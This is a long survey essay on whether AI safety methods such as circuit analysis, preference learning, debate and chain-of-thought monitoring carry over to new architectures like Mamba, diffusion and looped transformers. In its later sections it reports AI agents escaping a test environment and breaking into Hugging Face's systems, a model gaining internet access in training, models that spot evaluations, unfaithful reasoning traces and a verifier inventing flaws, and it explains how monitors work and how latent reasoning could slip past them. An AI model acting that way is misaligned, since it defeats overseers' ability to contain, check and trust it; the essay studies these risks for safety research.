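The study is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that many features have counterparts, but the 99.98% figure adds little to it. Nagaraj and colleagues also infer that circuit analysis and steering will likely transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity." They tested neither, and two models can share features without processing them the same way.

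### Searching for a copying circuit

If a text begins "Dana Okafor opened the meeting" and later repeats "Dana", a good language model will predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token. More generally, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. Researchers call this induction, and the circuit behind it is one of the best studied in transformers.

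In a transformer, a researcher could find the circuit as follows:

1. Make an altered text in which "Okafor" is replaced with "Lindqvist". The model should now predict "Lindqvist" after the second "Dana".
2. Run the original text again, but replace the output of one attention head with the output it had on the altered text. Repeat this for every head and record how much the score for "Okafor" drops each time.
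3. Look at where the most important heads direct their attention. One of them, the induction head, attends from the second "Dana" to "Okafor" and copies it into the prediction.
4. Find out how that head locates the right word. Alter the first "Dana" instead, replace the outputs of heads in earlier layers, and see which replacements disrupt the induction head. This leads to a previous-token head, which attends from "Okafor" to the word before it and records at the position of "Okafor" that this word was "Dana".

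The circuit consists of a previous-token head, which labels each word with the word before it, and an induction head, which looks for the label that matches the current word.

Mamba has no attention heads to test. Each of its layers instead combines information from different tokens through a short convolution, which mixes every token with the three before it, and a running state, which carries information over longer distances. Wang and colleagues therefore had to make the same kind of replacement elsewhere. They used 128 random sequences for each condition and placed the two occurrences of A between 8 and 128 tokens apart.

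They began with the running state just before the second A, because any information about the first A and B that the state carries forward must be there. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for B by about 9 points on average. Scores are logarithmic, so if the other scores stayed the same, the odds of predicting B would fall by a factor of about 8,000. Replacing the state in layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and replacing it in most other layers had almost none.

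They then found that the information entered the state in layer 17 at the token after B ("opened" in the example), rather than at A or B. Finally, they replaced the inputs to the short convolution and found that the convolution brings A and B together before passing them to the state.

| What the researchers replaced in Mamba | Where it mattered | Drop in the score for B |
|---|---|---|
| The running state before the second A, one layer at a time | Layer 17 | 8.1 to 10.2 |
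| | Layer 20 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| The input to layer 17's state, one position at a time | The token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| | B itself | Almost zero |
| The input to layer 17's convolution, with B altered | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| The input to layer 17's convolution, with A altered | A | 8.3 to 11.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use the same algorithm, which stores B together with the token before it and retrieves B when that token reappears. In Mamba, the convolution replaces the previous-token head, and the running state replaces the induction head's search through earlier positions. The researchers do not know why Mamba stores the pair one token late. An early test on another task, predicting which of two people receives an object, showed the same delay.

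The general finding transferred and helped the researchers decide what to look for, but the details did not transfer. A researcher who looked for stored information only at B, where a transformer keeps it, would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that Mamba had no copying circuit. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by inspection, without measuring their similarity, and both models are tiny by current standards.

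### Similar scores with different mechanisms

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models from scratch on a simpler version of the copying task. The model reads pairs of symbols followed by a question, such as

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → ?

The answer is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. The first C is the key, 3 is the value, and the last C is the query. The real task had 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

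To find out how each model solved the task, Arora and colleagues replaced the key with another symbol, so the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activity at a single position, between the first layer and the second. If restoring the value's position brought the answer back, the first layer must have recorded the key there, as in the transformer circuit. If restoring the query's position brought it back, the first layer must have completed the whole lookup alone.

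The table gives the average probability that the largest models assigned to the correct answer. The transformer uses standard attention. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. The other models are recurrent or convolutional.

| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
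| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The first column shows only that Mamba is slightly less accurate than the transformer. The last two columns show that it also does the task differently, completing the lookup in one layer, whereas the transformer and Based need two.

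Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer more closely. They had to load the trained weights into a slower implementation, because the faster one did not let them change values inside a layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the short convolution moved information about the key to the next key (F in the example), one position after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a model trained on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues therefore revised their first conclusion. Mamba does perform a form of induction, but both steps happen inside a single layer, where the original test could not distinguish them.

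The first test was designed around the structure of a transformer. When researchers applied it to Mamba, it gave an incomplete result with no obvious sign of failure. After a change of architecture, a safety team could make the same mistake if it looked for a dangerous mechanism only where it occurs in transformers.

The mechanism also depended on small design choices and on the task. Mamba could not learn the original task without its short convolution. Arora and colleagues then created a harder task in which related symbols, like "John" and "chicken" in "John had chicken and Mary had pork", can be any distance apart. Mamba learned this task even without the convolution and gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. On this task, Mamba used two layers and stored the information at the value, as a transformer does.

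So the name of an architecture is not enough to predict which circuit a model will learn. This makes it harder to plan for a particular successor to the transformer, but it also means that a very different design can learn a familiar circuit. The results come from artificial tasks and very small models, and Arora and colleagues say researchers still need to extend the analysis to real ones.

The experiment also supports interpretability. Accuracy tests did not reveal that Mamba and the transformer used different mechanisms, and a judge who saw only their answers could not have detected the difference either. This may not matter for a simple lookup, but it would if two models gave equally good answers in testing and one relied on a shortcut that failed in unfamiliar situations.

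### What text diffusion models require

Text diffusion models fill in many positions at once, but many interpretability experiments rely on a model producing one token at a time. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often use the next token as a measure of behavior, for instance by checking whether a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model may fill in the end of a reply before the beginning, so there may be no single moment to take this measurement.

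In masked diffusion, the most common type, the model starts with a text in which mask tokens hide some or all of the words, and replaces the masks with words over several rounds. The same layer therefore processes almost fully masked text in the first round and almost complete text in the last. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that the model's activity varies with the share of hidden tokens. An autoencoder trained only on nearly complete texts might not work in the early rounds, when the model may be determining the text's content. The researchers therefore trained autoencoders on activity sampled evenly across all levels of masking, using four models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters.

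They also had to adapt the logit lens, which is simpler than the tuned lens and needs no training. In an ordinary language model, the lens shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer. A diffusion model's predictions also develop from round to round, so the new version tracks when and where each token settles. They used it to choose which layers to study.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) handles masking differently. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the hidden positions, where the model has to predict a word, and another on the visible positions, which provide context. Both projects kept the sparse autoencoder's training objective and changed its training data.

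Circuit analysis may take more work to adapt to diffusion models. A diffusion model can use words on both sides of a gap, so researchers looking for a copying circuit have to consider word pairs that appear later in the text as well as earlier. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies how these models learn from patterns in the surrounding text. Developers can convert an ordinary language model into a diffusion model with further training, which lets researchers see unusually directly how a change of architecture affects existing circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines such conversions.

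Masked diffusion could even make some interpretability tasks easier. To estimate how much a word contributed to an answer, a researcher needs to compare the result with one produced without that word. Deleting the word from an ordinary model's input can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. A masked diffusion model is trained on masked text, so a mask is a natural stand-in for the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this argument and adds that generating text in any order allows cleaner interventions. The paper also presents its own diffusion model, Steerling, which includes a module for representing concepts, so its view of the design is not neutral.

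### Mixtures of experts, hybrids and latent reasoning

Changing even one part of a transformer can cause problems for an interpretability method. Many current models use mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues explain that activation patching in one layer may cause routers in later layers to send tokens to different experts. A researcher then cannot easily tell whether the output changed because of the patched information or because different experts processed the tokens.

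The number of possible paths also makes circuits harder to find. A router that chooses 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible pairs in each layer, while one that chooses 2 of 256 has 32,640. Some current models have 256 experts or more. Defenders of protocols could fairly point out that a debate judge would not need to know about the routing.

There is less evidence about hybrids that combine a state-space model with full attention. Paulo and colleagues excluded StripedHyena, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent model. Arora and colleagues tested a hybrid called Based, but it has only linear attention. Even so, its copying circuit used a convolution for the first step and linear attention for the second. In a larger hybrid, researchers might likewise have to trace information as it moves between a running state and attention,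 using different tools for each.

None of these experiments used a model with latent reasoning. Probes and autoencoders should still be useful, because the intermediate vectors are available. The lenses would be harder to use, since they translate activity into the next token, and a latent step might not correspond to any token. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's running state and got a story in French, which shows that researchers can influence later text by editing a vector that a model carries forward. But RWKV still writes a token at every step, so researchers could immediately read the effect of the edit. They would have far less to check in a model that took 50 silent steps before answering. Even for Mamba and RWKV, Barez and colleagues consider it an open question how to trace causes through many updates of the state.

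### Models that do not use language

Nearly all of these models learned from text. Wang et al. and Nagaraj et al. compared models with very similar training data, so their results cannot show whether the features would still match if both the data and the architecture changed. Arora et al. used no human language, but they still trained their models to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

The methods also relied on text. Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors from written questions, and their lens decoded activity into words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read passages that activated each feature and rate how complex the feature was. Activation patching depends less on language, but it works best when researchers can change one meaningful item and nothing else, such as by replacing "Okafor" with "Lindqvist". In a robot's stream of camera images and touch readings, it is less clear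 what counts as one item.

Research on images gives some reason for optimism. Barez and colleagues note that circuit analysis began with networks that recognize images. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which use a network called a U-Net to remove noise from an image over many steps. However, these generators take written prompts, so language influences their internal processing. People can also recognize what an image shows, which makes it easier to name the features that respond to it. A feature that responds to a particular combination of pressure, joint angle and speed would be much harder to name. None of these experiments tested a system trained on such data.

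## What survived the earlier move to transformer language models

AI safety research has already gone through one change of architecture. In 2017 many researchers were studying agents that played video games or networks that classified images, and by about 2021 most had moved to transformer language models. Attention replaced convolution, models were first trained on large amounts of text, and their outputs became text that people had to read instead of behavior they could watch. Replacing a transformer with Mamba would change much less, so the earlier move is a harder test of what carries over.

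Debate offers little evidence about the move to transformers, because after the digit game nearly all experiments on it used language. Learning from human preferences has a longer record. People compare a system's outputs, and the system is trained to produce more of what they prefer. This is a very simple oversight protocol, because people see only what the system does and no second system points out its mistakes.

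### Human preferences in games and simulated robots

Most people can recognize a good backflip, but few could write a formula for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore had people watch pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. If r(A) is the total predicted reward for clip A, then

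P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. One simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

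Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They also kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### The same method with text

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early transformer language model. It kept the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. People now chose the best of four passages of text, so the formula above gained two terms in the denominator.

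Unlike the game agents, which started with random behavior, the language model and its reward model both started as copies of the pretrained GPT-2. Predicting whether people will like a passage, as the reward model does, requires understanding it.

Pretraining also gave the model something to lose, so Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward used in training was

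R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model being trained is 100 times as likely as the original to write a response, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test that rewarded cheerful text, the model produced disconnected strings such as "easily easily easily".

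With the penalty and 5,000 comparisons, the method worked well for simple changes of style. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to a wide range of requests from GPT-3 users. They trace the method directly to the work on Atari and simulated robots. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of good responses, most of them written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reward model learned from these comparisons with the same formula as in 2017.

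Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was fine-tuned with human feedback, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about computer code and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either. Pretraining had allowed the same amount of human feedback to achieve more, so the change of architecture made human feedback more valuable as an oversight protocol.

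### Failures that appeared with language

The Pong agent's endless rallies would have been obvious to anyone watching. Some of the failures with text were harder to notice because the judges had helped cause them.

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Contractors preferred the results to summaries written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source better than either model's summaries. The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the instructions did not forbid it. The researchers suspect that some contractors also used copying as a quick test of accuracy, which let them work faster. The researchers did not catch this during training.

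A different failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced nonsense. With both reversed, the model still wrote fluently but learned to produce the text people rated lowest, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

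A general language model can also lose skills that its training doesn't reward, whereas an agent trained only to play Pong has no other skills to lose. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made GPT-3 worse at some tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning.

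InstructGPT still made up facts, hedged at length on simple questions and accepted false premises. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers measured whether its statements were true, but they could not measure honesty. That would have required knowing what the model believed, which only work on its internals could have shown.

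### Circuits in an image network

Interpretability researchers were meanwhile studying InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The essay *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as part of a series on the network's circuits. It described features such as detectors for curves and for dogs' heads seen from any angle, according to *Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

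One of the main methods was feature visualization. A researcher picks a neuron, starts with an image of random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active. If the image fills with curves, the neuron probably detects curves. The researcher then checks this guess with real photographs and examines the weights that connect the neuron to others.

The work on curves went furthest. *Curve Detectors* describes neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, whatever their color, texture or brightness, and together cover every orientation. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to detect them the same way. The new neurons responded to test curves roughly as the originals did, which is unusually strong evidence that the explanation was right.

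### Rebuilding the methods for transformers

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began the same project for language models. They wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought in the context of language models." Transformers have attention heads, which have no counterpart in convolutional networks. Their layers also communicate through a running total whose individual coordinates have no special meaning, so researchers cannot read it one number at a time, the way they read InceptionV1's neurons.

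The running total also made a new method possible. Because it is a sum, researchers can split the model's output into separate contributions:

score for each next token = direct path + head 1 + head 2 + …

The direct path skips every layer. Multiplying its weights together gives a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with one layer, each attention head adds two more tables. One shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. A head might make "bow" more likely after "her" if "violin" appeared earlier. In models with two layers, Elhage and colleagues found the copying circuit that later researchers looked for in Mamba. The circuit worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

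These models were tiny and had no feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The researchers had made little progress on those blocks because they had found few neurons with a clear meaning. InceptionV1 also had neurons with several meanings, but the problem was worse in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars with one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

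Anthropic researchers first tried to change the models. In June 2022, according to the index of the company's Transformer Circuits Thread papers, they published an alternative activation function that gave more neurons a recognizable meaning. Sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged, proved more influential. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to language models.

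Some older methods needed no such replacement. Researchers had trained linear probes on image classifiers, and they soon used them to study what BERT, a transformer from 2018, encoded about grammar. Ablation, which removes part of a network's activity to see what changes, also carried over, but Elhage and colleagues had to extend it to measure the effect of one attention head acting through another. They recorded every head's attention pattern, held the patterns fixed, and ran the model several more times, each time feeding in the heads' saved outputs from the previous run. The change in the model's error between runs showed that paths through more than one head mattered very little in their two-layer model.

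Feature visualization became much less important. It gradually adjusts an input to activate a feature more strongly, which works for pixels but does not produce readable text, because there is nothing halfway between the words "cat" and "contract". Researchers instead collect real passages that activate the feature. Sharkey and colleagues list feature visualization as early work in the field, and probes and sparse autoencoders as more recent work.

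### Scoring the two programs

The same rule can apply to both programs at four levels: ideas (general strategies), methods, tools (which researchers build to carry out a method), and findings. In the table, "kept" means researchers could use the item on language models with at most some retraining, "changed" means they had to redesign it, and "lost" means it was of little use to them.

| Level | Learning from human preferences | Interpretability |
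|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Kept: people judge behavior, and a model learns to predict their judgments | Kept: networks contain features, and circuits connect them |
| Methods | Kept: comparisons, reward model. Changed: starting point, protection against exploiting the reward model | Kept: linear probes, simple ablation. Changed: reading circuits from weights. Mostly lost: feature visualization |
| Tools | Lost: trained reward models, game and robot simulators | Lost: images of what each neuron detects, catalogs of neurons |
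| Findings | Kept: people compare more consistently than they score. Changed: when fresh comparisons are needed. Lost: how many are needed | Kept: one neuron can have several meanings. Lost: curve detectors, dog-head detectors and their circuits |

Ziegler and colleagues found that their contractors' ratings from 1 to 10 drifted as the model changed, which confirmed that people struggle to give consistent scores. But collecting new comparisons during training, which had been essential in Pong, made no difference for the style tasks and seemed to help only with summaries.

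Ideas survived about equally well in the two programs, and tools fared badly in both. Preference learning kept somewhat more of its methods, because its central procedure survived intact while interpretability lost one of its main ones. The largest difference is in the findings, and it matters more than it appears to in the table. Preference researchers mainly produce a procedure for training the next system, so losing the old comparison counts did little harm. Interpretability researchers often mainly produce explanations of particular networks. The explanation of how InceptionV1 detects curves is still correct, but it does not help anyone check a chatbot.

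*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) credits the discovery of the copying circuit in transformers with helping researchers design better alternatives, including Based, one of the models in the previous section. A finding is more likely to remain useful when designers build the mechanism it describes into the next architecture.

### How long recovery took

How long each program took to get results with transformer language models depends on the starting date. The table counts the months to each program's first result with these models and to a more substantial one. The first row counts from each program's own work on the older systems, in June 2017 for preferences and March 2020 for circuits. The second row counts from the release of GPT-2 in February 2019.

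| Clock starts at | Preferences: GPT-2 | Preferences: InstructGPT | Interpretability: copying circuit | Interpretability: sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's earlier work | 27 months | 57 months | 21 months | 43 months |
| Release of GPT-2 | 7 months | 37 months | 34 months | 56 months |

Interpretability looks faster in the first row and slower in the second. The second row is more relevant to a safety team because it measures how long a new kind of model existed before the research caught up. It is somewhat unfair to interpretability, though, because the researchers who studied InceptionV1 in 2020 could have switched to language models sooner.

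The endpoints also differ in difficulty. By March 2022, preference learning worked on a 175-billion-parameter model with real users. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues were studying a one-layer transformer, whereas earlier interpretability work had explained part of a full image classifier. Measured against its earlier results, interpretability had only partly recovered after 56 months.

### How much one case can support

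This comparison covers only one change of architecture, and a few different choices about what to count would change the scores. Some of the same researchers also worked on these methods before and after the change. Paul Christiano helped write all three of the papers on preferences described here. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the first two and on the first transformer circuits paper, and Chris Olah studied both InceptionV1 and transformers. People who already know a method will look for ways to keep it and will quietly drop whatever seems unlikely to work, so it is hard to tell how much the ideas survived because they were general and how much because the same people kept working on them.

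Preference learning also had commercial support because it made models more useful to customers, so its survival is weaker evidence that it makes dangerous systems safe. Potts cites GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025, as a safety problem addressed without interpretability, as far as is publicly known. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and its developer fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts says he still can't point to a safety success for interpretability. Interpretability therefore had less proven safety value to lose when the architecture changed, which makes its losses look smaller than they might be next time.

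Both eras also relied on neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the earlier move says nothing about a system of another kind.

The direction of the change may matter most. The move toward language made it easier for people to state what they wanted and for a system to explain itself. It also made interpretability harder, because people can't take in text at a glance as they can an image. A move from language models to robots that learn from cameras could reverse some of this. Feature visualization, for instance, might become useful again. People could still compare video clips, which is how preference learning began, but this works only when they can tell what they are watching. In the Atari game Qbert, where short clips can be confusing, the agent that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level.

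## What is used on deployed systems, and how it fares as they change

Preference learning reached users about three years after GPT-2. Debate dates from 2018 and has taken longer. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that "there is no documented case" of frontier labs using scalable oversight protocols in production. If they are right, a change of architecture that disrupted debate would affect little that developers rely on today.

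### Oversight protocols in production

Bodkin and colleagues make this claim in passing, without a survey of what labs do. Labs also keep parts of their training secret, so a lack of documented cases is only moderate evidence that there are none.

Whether Bodkin and colleagues' claim holds depends on what counts as a protocol. Preference learning is a simple protocol, and having one model check another's actions could count as one too. They discuss such checks separately, as control techniques, which they say developers already apply to AI agents as they run. Their claim about protocols is more plausible if it refers to debate and amplification. For example, the debate training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind was a research experiment.

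Bodkin and colleagues worry that people will run out of time to read AI systems' work long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as saying that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. This informal review has no opponent and no human judge, so the debate theorems do not apply to it. Doubly-efficient debate would in theory help with the volume, because it needs only a fixed number of human judgments.

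### Critiques of critiques in mathematics

Li and colleagues mention a possible exception to the claim. They write that large-scale training for mathematics has relied on a "debate-like training protocol", and they cite *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write proofs.

Developers often reward a model for reaching the correct final answer, but many proofs have no numerical answer to check, and a model can get the right answer through faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's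 score and s′ was the verifier's.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but justifying it with flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole by training a meta-verifier, which reads the critique and rates whether the flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating, so a verifier that invented flaws could lose the entire reward.

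The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. Apart from a check on formatting, its reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave its own proof, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. The table shows the reward when m is 1, the highest rating.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
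|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore does best by writing a correct proof, but if it fails, it earns more by admitting the failure.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier critique each proof many times and took a majority vote on whether each critique was valid. If enough valid critiques gave the proof its lowest score, they used that score as the label. If no critique found a real flaw, the label was 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

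The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. The average quality score of the verifier's critiques also rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence because the scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well on it.

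Like debate, the procedure assumes that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. But the verifier does not compete with the model that writes the proofs, and no weaker judge makes the final decision. By the end of training, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. The goal was better mathematics, not catching a system that deliberately deceives its overseers. DeepSeek's work therefore shows that part of debate's mechanism is practical at scale, but only partly contradicts Bodkin and colleagues.

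Much of the work would remain usable after a change of architecture if the new model still wrote its proofs in natural language. The mathematicians' labels describe written proofs, whatever system wrote them, and the existing verifier could start grading the new model's proofs immediately. DeepSeek would have to keep training the verifier as the new model's mistakes became more subtle.

### Internal analysis in OpenAI's monitoring

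Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also uses interpretability to help monitor its frontier reinforcement learning runs, its evaluations and its staff's use of Codex, a coding agent. Activation probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use. AI agents can investigate the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

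OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, when another model gained internet access during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

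The September case is better evidence than the replay of the July case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it ran the replay. Both results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the probes added beyond the models that read text. Probes can detect a pattern even if nobody understands how the model produces it, so their use in production is weak evidence about the value of explaining circuits.

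Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers would have to explain their work to an independent auditor without help from AI. The researchers would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because that would exceed what the industry currently understands. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to some serious failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. But they consider it unclear whether current methods of studying a model's mechanisms can handle these failures.

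Internal analysis could be most useful when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models suspected that they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions sampled from real use of Codex. The researchers could measure this because the models wrote it down. If a model didn't mention its suspicion, researchers would need evidence from its internal activity.

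### Architecture changes already in use

Developers have already built alternatives to the standard transformer. Hybrids of attention and state-space layers, such as StripedHyena, had reached 7 billion parameters by 2024, and Inception released its text diffusion model Mercury 3 in October 2026. Both kinds of model still produce text that a judge can read.

Latent reasoning is a greater concern for overseers because it can reduce how much a model needs to write. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, February 2025) presented a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of layers as many times as the user wants before producing a token. One advantage the paper lists is that the model can capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words.

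This design is called a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, describes a 2026 example called Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, which makes it 44 layers deep without adding weights. Raschka thinks the worry about looped transformers is exaggerated, since they only reuse layers.

A transformer's depth limits how much sequential work it can do before it has to write a token. While the model works on a token, information can only travel up through the layers, and it can return to the bottom only through a token the model writes. If a calculation requires 440 layers of work in strict sequence, a model with 22 layers needs at least 20 passes and has to write something after each one, while a model with 44 layers needs only 10. Running the 22 layers twice in a loop therefore reduces the need to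 write by no more than doubling the number of ordinary layers would. Running them 20 times could complete the whole calculation without writing anything.

OpenAI's Astra is the most prominent example. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that part of the model is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the safety experts' concern on social media, saying that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little reasoning in a single pass. As Hashim notes, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

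Some critics worried more about what would follow. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy the design and add more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might," and asked him to help write an industry standard for readable reasoning.

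### The chain of thought as a safety method

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper has more than 40 authors, including Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

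They give two reasons why the method can work. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, as explained above. On easier tasks it doesn't have to reason in writing, but it may still tend to. This tendency is a weaker basis for safety than the need, because training could remove it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring resembles oversight protocols in that it requires only an overseer that can read text, and it resembles interpretability in that the text is part of the model's computation. During reinforcement learning, developers usually reward only the final result, not the reasoning behind it. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to activations in this respect, since it may contain information that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

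This makes the method risky to combine with some kinds of oversight training. If a protocol rewarded models for private reasoning that looked good to a judge, the reasoning might reflect the model's real decisions less faithfully. Korbak and colleagues also think supervising the reasoning might improve a model's behavior enough to be worth this loss. Debate avoids at least the most direct form of the conflict when it rewards only the arguments a model presents to the judge.

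The method had limits even before developers began to change the architecture of their leading models. Exame describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in a later paper that a hint can influence the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that the hint test had counted as unfaithful.

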